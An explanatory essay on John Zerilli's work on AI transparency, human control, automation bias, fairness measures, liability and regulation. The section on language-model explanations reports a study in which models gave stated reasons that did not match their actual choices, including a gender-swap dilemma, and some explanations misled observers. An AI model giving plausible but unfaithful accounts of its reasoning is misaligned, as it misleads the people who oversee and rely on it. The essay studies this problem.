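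Another of Zerilli's examples causes trouble for his view. In it, a program scores prisoners on their age and criminal record, which correlate with race, but has no information about race itself. Zerilli concedes that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading, but thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores. Yet he also holds that a justification requires knowing that the cited factors were "in fact operative", and race was not one of the program's inputs, so the explanation could predict the scores well and still name the wrong cause. A prisoner who relied on it might challenge the use of information that the program never had.

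Zerilli does require deeper, design-level explanations in some situations, most obviously when the short explanation predicts badly. He also expects them from very simple systems, whose output hardly amounts to a decision and whose workings are easy to describe.

Sometimes people know the system's reason but not how to interpret it. Software might find, for example, that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover. The likely cause is that hospitals treat them more aggressively, but a doctor who knew only that asthma improved a patient's predicted outcome might treat the patient less urgently. Finally, engineers need to understand a system in depth to prevent and repair malfunctions.

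The exception for malfunctions covers the Boeing crash, but someone has to suspect a fault before asking for the deeper explanation. A short account of the flight software might have been enough to predict its behaviour well until the sensor failed.

Zerilli only partly answers the dog detector example. He thinks an approximation doesn't have to be faithful to the network's calculations if it predicts well. But he admits that when many features matter about equally, a short list of them may not predict well and a full list may be too long to understand. By his own rule, such a system would need a deeper explanation, which is roughly what Günther and Kasirzadeh wanted.

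Zerilli barely touches Hill's objection. He assumes that the systems he discusses are "not sophisticated enough to harbour deceptive motivations", so nobody needs to doubt their good faith. That assumption was reasonable for networks that classify pictures or score prisoners, but it is less obviously true of current language models, which can write persuasive explanations of their own answers.

### Do language models' reasons predict what they do?

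Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in effect tested Zerilli's criterion. They had 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, choose between two answers to a question and explain their choice. The tasks included judging whether a patient had heart disease and predicting whether an employee would soon leave. A second model then predicted how the first would answer a similar question with one or two details changed. It did this once without the explanation and once with it.

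The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement each model's explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, if the second model was right 80% of the time without the explanations and 85% with them, the gain would be 5 points out of a possible 20, or 25%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Explanations from all 18 models helped, and they helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own workings that outsiders lack. But even the best models' explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong guesses. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five models used as guessers were wrong after reading them.

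In one moral dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

This looks like the hidden discrimination that worries Hill, but the study didn't find it everywhere. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the person's education or occupation had been changed, but not if their sex, race or age had. Mayne and colleagues think most failures occur because the reasoning is hard to put into words, rather than because of an attempt to hide bias.

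Zerilli's benchmark is that a machine's explanations should predict its behaviour at least as well as people's explanations predict theirs. The study had no human comparison, and Zerilli concedes that the human side may be impossible to quantify, so his benchmark is hard to apply. The results do show that a language model's fluent explanation can help people predict its decisions but still leave them wrong about many.

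Models can also learn to report the kind of weights that the car insurer gave its customers. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on the choices of 100 imaginary people with randomly generated preferences, such as how much someone cared about a flat's ceiling height. The training examples never stated the preferences. When the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights its choices revealed, where 1 would be a perfect match. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74.

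### Explanations can make supervisors less careful

An explanation that helps a claimant to appeal may not help the person who supervises the machine. In *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022) reviewed research on how people respond to such information. They describe a spectrum from opposition, where people reject a tool out of distrust, to loafing, where automation complacency or automation bias leads them to leave the work to it. Vigilance, the ideal, lies between the two.

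A poor or confusing explanation may put people off a good tool, while too much detail can overload them, so that they follow the tool when it is wrong. Zerilli and colleagues suggest that other information may often be more useful, such as how confident the system is in a particular answer or how well it has been performing lately. They also recommend shifting tasks between person and machine as circumstances change, which extends the idea of complementary allocation.

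People also seem willing to keep using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, provided they can adjust its forecasts. Even a slight adjustment may be enough. Allowing adjustments might reduce opposition, but if people hardly care how much control they have, a designer could reassure them with a control too weak to correct a serious error. They would then trust the system more without having meaningful human control over it.

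The review concludes that overcoming aversion to algorithms is likely to matter more in the longer term than curbing excessive trust. Later evidence is mixed. In the West Point study, undue distrust was the more common mistake, but the radiologists and the people who used Jones and colleagues' chatbot often followed bad advice. For supervisors like those radiologists, too much trust looks like the more urgent problem.

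## What does A Citizen's Guide tell the public, and what laws does Zerilli want?

The chapters on control and transparency in *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* cover much of the same material as the two papers, but for readers who don't follow academic journals. Zerilli told Popular Science Books in *John Zerilli* (2021) that there were already excellent books on single issues such as discrimination and privacy, but no user-friendly guide to all the big ones. He said some of those books also felt like investigative journalism, which he thought less useful to people who "just want to get up to speed quickly". He and his co-authors wanted to explain the technology in more depth than most popular books do.

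The four who wrote the papers also wrote *A Citizen's Guide*, together with John Danaher, Joy Liddicoat and Merel Noorman. Zerilli said in a 2023 episode of the Multiverses podcast, *AI, Risk, Fairness & Responsibility*, that he wrote about half of the book. Co-authors with more expertise gave him notes for the rest, and he reworked them so that the whole book would read in one voice.

### What the book covers

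The ten chapters of A Citizen's Guide, summarised in Forbes's review, explain how machine learning works and then cover transparency, bias, responsibility and liability, control, privacy, autonomy, government, employment and regulation. The most concrete advice comes at the end, where the authors suggest a national AI agency similar to the US Food and Drug Administration. For accidents with self-driving cars, they favour no-fault compensation, which pays injured people regardless of who was to blame. New Zealand's ACC works this way, and Zerilli said on the podcast that he had once claimed from it without trouble.

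The book also covers statistical definitions of fairness, which can conflict. Zerilli explained two of them on the podcast. The first treats a tool as fair if it makes each kind of mistake equally often in every group. The second, known as calibration, requires a score to mean the same thing for every group. If two groups reoffend at different rates, no tool can meet both standards unless it makes no mistakes.

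| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners released | 100 | 100 |
| Prisoners who reoffend | 50 | 32 |
| Marked high risk | 50, of whom 40 reoffend | 20, of whom 16 reoffend |
| Marked low risk | 50, of whom 10 reoffend | 80, of whom 16 reoffend |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly marked high risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Reoffenders wrongly marked low risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

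This tool is calibrated, because in both groups 80% of the people it marks as high risk reoffend. But among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A are more than three times as likely to get the high-risk label as those in group B. A parole board that made the same predictions without a computer would have the same problem.

Zerilli was impressed by the philosopher Brian Hedden's argument that calibration is the only one of these measures that matters. Hedden describes a procedure that everyone would accept as fair, and shows that it would count as unfair by every measure except calibration. The podcast's host, James Robinson, replied that our intuitions about the procedure might be wrong.

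Leaving out sensitive information can also be unfair. Men are much more likely to reoffend than women, so a program that ignored sex would overstate the risk that women would reoffend. Zerilli thought this would be tremendously unfair to them.

### What did reviewers think?

Karl Reimer reviewed *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* for the London School of Economics in October 2021. He praised its clear explanations and said it deserved a wide readership, but found it uneven and thinly spread. The chapter on government, for example, discusses the controversy over how England's exam regulator calibrated school grades. Reimer thought the book tended to identify a problem, give some cases and end with a call to think carefully. He wanted it to address whether an AI system could have legitimate authority of its own.

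Reimer also questioned whether control needed a whole chapter. This is his least convincing criticism, since the chapter draws on the authors' own research. He took the control problem to be about when people should delegate control to AI, which leaves out why they supervise it badly after delegating control.

Reviewers disagreed about how readable the book was. Reimer found it accessible to a wide audience. Brian Clegg, in Popular Science Books' *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), called it a very good book but "a bit of a trudge" in places. Achintya Rao, in *Friend or foe?* (2021), thought it thorough but complained of "excruciating" legal detail.

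The reviewers also disagreed about the double-standard argument. Clegg thought it was very important to compare machines with people. Rao was largely unconvinced, because judges often do explain their verdicts. The Forbes reviewer called the premise silly because people build AI systems. Günther and Kasirzadeh made the same objection, among others.

MIT Press published *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* in hardback in 2021 and in paperback in late 2025. The paperback appears to be a reprint, because MIT Press lists both editions at 232 pages and its paperback listing mentions no revisions.

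The book's picture of what AI does is now out of date. According to Rao, the book concentrates on predictive models, such as those that tell wolves from huskies or judge whether someone is a good credit risk. Current systems also write text and software and carry out long tasks themselves. A bank employee can read a credit score before deciding on a loan, but someone who supervises an AI agent may have to check hundreds of small decisions after the agent has acted on them.

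### What would Zerilli change?

Zerilli set out his own proposals in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview for the AI2050 research programme. The interview is undated, but he was at Edinburgh at the time.

Zerilli began with the difference between older government software and machine learning. An older program might take an official through a flow chart and remind them to check whether a welfare recipient had worked in the past three months. Agencies now use algorithms to predict fraud, employability and reoffending. He thinks buying these from private firms is especially dangerous, because an agency that doesn't know exactly what it is getting may let the supplier make law by stealth.

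Zerilli thinks the most obvious risk is that nobody evaluates a new tool before use or monitors it afterwards. He would require an impact assessment first and regular audits later. He also listed other measures.

| Proposal | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Oversight body | It would set standards, accredit and audit |
| Professional body for computer scientists | It would admit members, enforce a code of ethics and expel people who broke it |
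| Disclosure of source code | Firms would ideally give their code to the oversight body, including in a form that citizens, journalists and judges could understand |
| Stronger data protection | The law would cover what firms infer about people and restrict what they do with data |
| Due process in the private sector | Firms would owe people fair procedures |
| Rules on political advertising | Targeted adverts would face stricter rules and audits |
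| Changes to the largest platforms | The state might take part ownership of services such as Twitter and Facebook, or force them to restructure |

The rule on inferred data would fill a gap. The Forbes review describes a young woman who received pregnancy adverts at home before she had told her parents. She had never told the company she was pregnant, so a law that protected only what people disclose would not have helped her.

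Some of the other measures would need more detail than Zerilli gives. Source code reveals little about why a neural network reached a decision, so the version for ordinary readers would matter more than the code. A professional body would have limited power unless membership were compulsory, since an expelled programmer could otherwise keep working.

Zerilli accepts that each country would have to implement many of these ideas separately. He thinks an agreement between the United States, the European Union and a few Australasian countries could still achieve a lot, with or without China, though the diplomacy might take years.

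### The kindly slave-owner

Zerilli bases his case for regulating the big technology companies on non-domination, the idea in republican political philosophy that people are free only if no one has unchecked power to interfere with their choices. He therefore doesn't need to show that the companies have done anything wrong. Zerilli credits Jamie Susskind, a scholar of technology and law, with showing him how the idea applies to AI.

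The standard example is a kindly slave-owner who never interferes with his slaves, or who is so gullible that they can always talk him into giving them what they want. They still aren't free, because he could change his mind at any time. If freedom meant only that nobody was actually interfering, it would be hard to explain what was wrong with their situation.

According to Zerilli, many AI and technology firms are in a position like the slave-owner's. He hopes that Facebook didn't knowingly help to spread targeted misinformation before the 2016 American election. But he thinks people are less free because such a firm could do so, even if it never does, and he wants regulation to limit the opportunity for abuse.

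A slave can't leave, but anyone can close a Facebook account, which weakens the comparison for individual users. Closing an account doesn't, however, protect anyone from the result of an election that the platform has influenced. The argument is therefore strongest for companies that shape public debate and weaker for, say, a firm that sells scheduling software.

A harder problem is that regulation gives power to the state, which could abuse it too. Part public ownership of Facebook might let a government influence what its critics can say. Republican theorists usually answer that power doesn't dominate people if they can effectively check it, for example through courts and elections. On that view, an independent auditor fits the argument better than part public ownership does. Zerilli raised public ownership only as a possibility, and restructuring might reduce a company's power without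 giving it to anyone else.

### Why does Zerilli think people are owed reasons?

The 2018 paper on transparency was mostly about what kind of explanation is good enough. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *The ethical value of transparent AI*, Zerilli says why people should get explanations at all. He says that explaining ourselves to one another is an essential part of being social animals, and he regards explaining actions to the people they affect as one of the clearest signs of respect for them.

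This gives a bank a reason to explain why it refused a loan even if the refusal was correct and the applicant could do nothing to change it. By explaining, the bank would treat the applicant as someone who makes decisions about their own life. The article also gives a practical reason, since people can plan their affairs if they understand how a system makes decisions.

Respect also helps to explain his interest in procedural fairness, or due process, which generally includes a fair chance to put your case to an unbiased decision-maker. In *Training Forward*, a later King's College London interview, Zerilli says he has been studying how fair procedures give a government legitimacy. He wants government AI to meet the standard of procedural fairness that people already enjoy. Otherwise, an agency that replaced an official with software could take away a right that nobody had voted to abolish.

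Private companies generally don't owe their customers procedural fairness. In the AI2050 interview, Zerilli said he was keen on such a duty, among other measures. At King's, he said more tentatively that he was examining whether it might be a good idea.

### Does existing law already cover AI?

In the King's interview, which seems to date from 2025, Zerilli gives a different impression of how much new law he wants. "Call me old-fashioned," he says, and argues that existing law already touches nearly every current or even conceivable development in technology. He thinks this is true even of a manufacturer's liability for "rogue AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work). Parliament might still pass a statute on such liability, but mainly to set out clearly what judges could already work out from earlier cases.

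He had explained on the podcast how this might work. An injured person sues whoever seems to be at fault, and that defendant can bring in anyone else who may share the blame. In a negligence case, the court asks who had a duty to take care, what harm they could reasonably have foreseen and what they should have done to prevent it. It then asks whether their failure caused the damage. Zerilli saw no reason why these principles would stop working for AI, so he rejected the common worry about a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does.

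Zerilli accepted that an AI might one day be a defendant itself, if it could examine its own reasons and change them. For AI that can't do this, he cited a precedent from the 19th century, when courts held owners responsible for sheep that wandered next door and ate the neighbour's grass, even though sheep have minds of their own.

But negligence and the rule about sheep can lead to different outcomes. A company might escape a negligence claim because nobody could have predicted what its system would do, whereas the sheep's owner has to pay even if he was careful. Existing law includes both approaches, but someone still has to decide which one applies to AI. That decision is more than tidying up, because it could determine whether a company has to compensate its victims.

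The two interviews conflict less than they appear to. Liability law mostly deals with harm after it has happened, while audits and impact assessments are meant to prevent it. At King's, Zerilli accepts that new laws may be needed to formalise standards for developers, and says their purpose is to protect rights that people already have. Much of his earlier list serves that purpose.

The proposals based on non-domination are harder to reconcile with Zerilli's view, in the King's interview, of what existing law can do. A court can compensate someone whom a company has injured, but it generally can't help a person whose only complaint is that the company has too much power. Due process from private firms would also be a new right for their customers. If Zerilli still supports these measures, he needs more new law than the interview suggests. He did claim only that existing law could deal with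 "most" problems, and he thought AI might force society to reconsider copyright.

### What has Zerilli said about AI risk?

In the announcement for *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence*, his 2021 Cambridge Festival talk with Whittlestone, Zerilli wrote that stories about runaway superintelligence distract from the real problem of control. He thought people were already surrendering control to machines "too stupid to handle the tasks they're charged with".

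On the podcast two years later, he argued that a technology's sophistication and its danger are separate questions. A security breach at a biological laboratory or a failure in the fairly simple software that runs a nuclear power station could cause a catastrophe without any advance in AI, while a very advanced AI might pose no existential risk. He also worried about harm to women and minorities, which may be a matter of life and death for an individual even if it doesn't threaten the species.

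These examples show that simple systems can be very dangerous, but they don't show that greater sophistication adds no danger. Most people who discuss existential risk mean threats to humanity's survival, and a nuclear accident could be devastating without being one. Zerilli himself feared that hobbyists working in garages might adapt language models to attack hospitals or erase court records, which he compared to everyone carrying a biohazard in their back pocket. That danger depends on how capable AI becomes, because a model that could barely write code would be much less useful to them.

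Zerilli wondered whether general intelligence might require something like a metabolism, in which food becomes part of the body as well as supplying energy. If so, researchers might have to create artificial life before AGI. He stressed that he didn't know, and he didn't rule out AGI or claim that it would be safe.

He was more definite about ChatGPT, which he rarely used in 2023 because he didn't trust its answers. Robinson suggested OpenAI had done people a favour by releasing a system with such obvious faults. Zerilli disagreed because he suspected ChatGPT wasn't fallible enough to put people on their guard.

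### Does the EU's AI Act deal with the control problem?

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention automation bias by name. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many tools used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that overseers can override an output or stop the system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that providers must also enable overseers to be aware of automation bias. Banks (2026) writes in *Judges-in-the-loop?* that deployers, the organisations that use a system, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

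Lawmakers therefore share much of Zerilli's diagnosis. The power to override or stop a system is close to what his group mean by meaningful human control, and by mentioning automation bias, lawmakers recognise that people may not use that power.

Article 14 still leaves a person to watch the machine, whereas the group would rather divide the work so that people have something useful to do. Making people aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough, because training and instructions failed to prevent it in earlier experiments. The Act also lets overseers overrule a tool that is much better than they are, which the group fear would introduce mistakes.

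Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the law on related grounds. They argue that it focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. They also question whether the Act should only require awareness of this bias instead of regulating the risk itself. They propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers be accountable.

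Their point about context applies well to ACC's newer tool. Its developer could warn staff about automation bias, but ACC decides how many flagged claims each person must review and how the form asks for a second opinion. A warning won't be enough if the workload leaves staff no time to disagree.

The duty of oversight was due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*. Zerilli said in 2023 that the next five years or so of EU regulation would be the closest thing to a randomised controlled trial of whether such laws work, but most of that time will have passed before the oversight duty applies.
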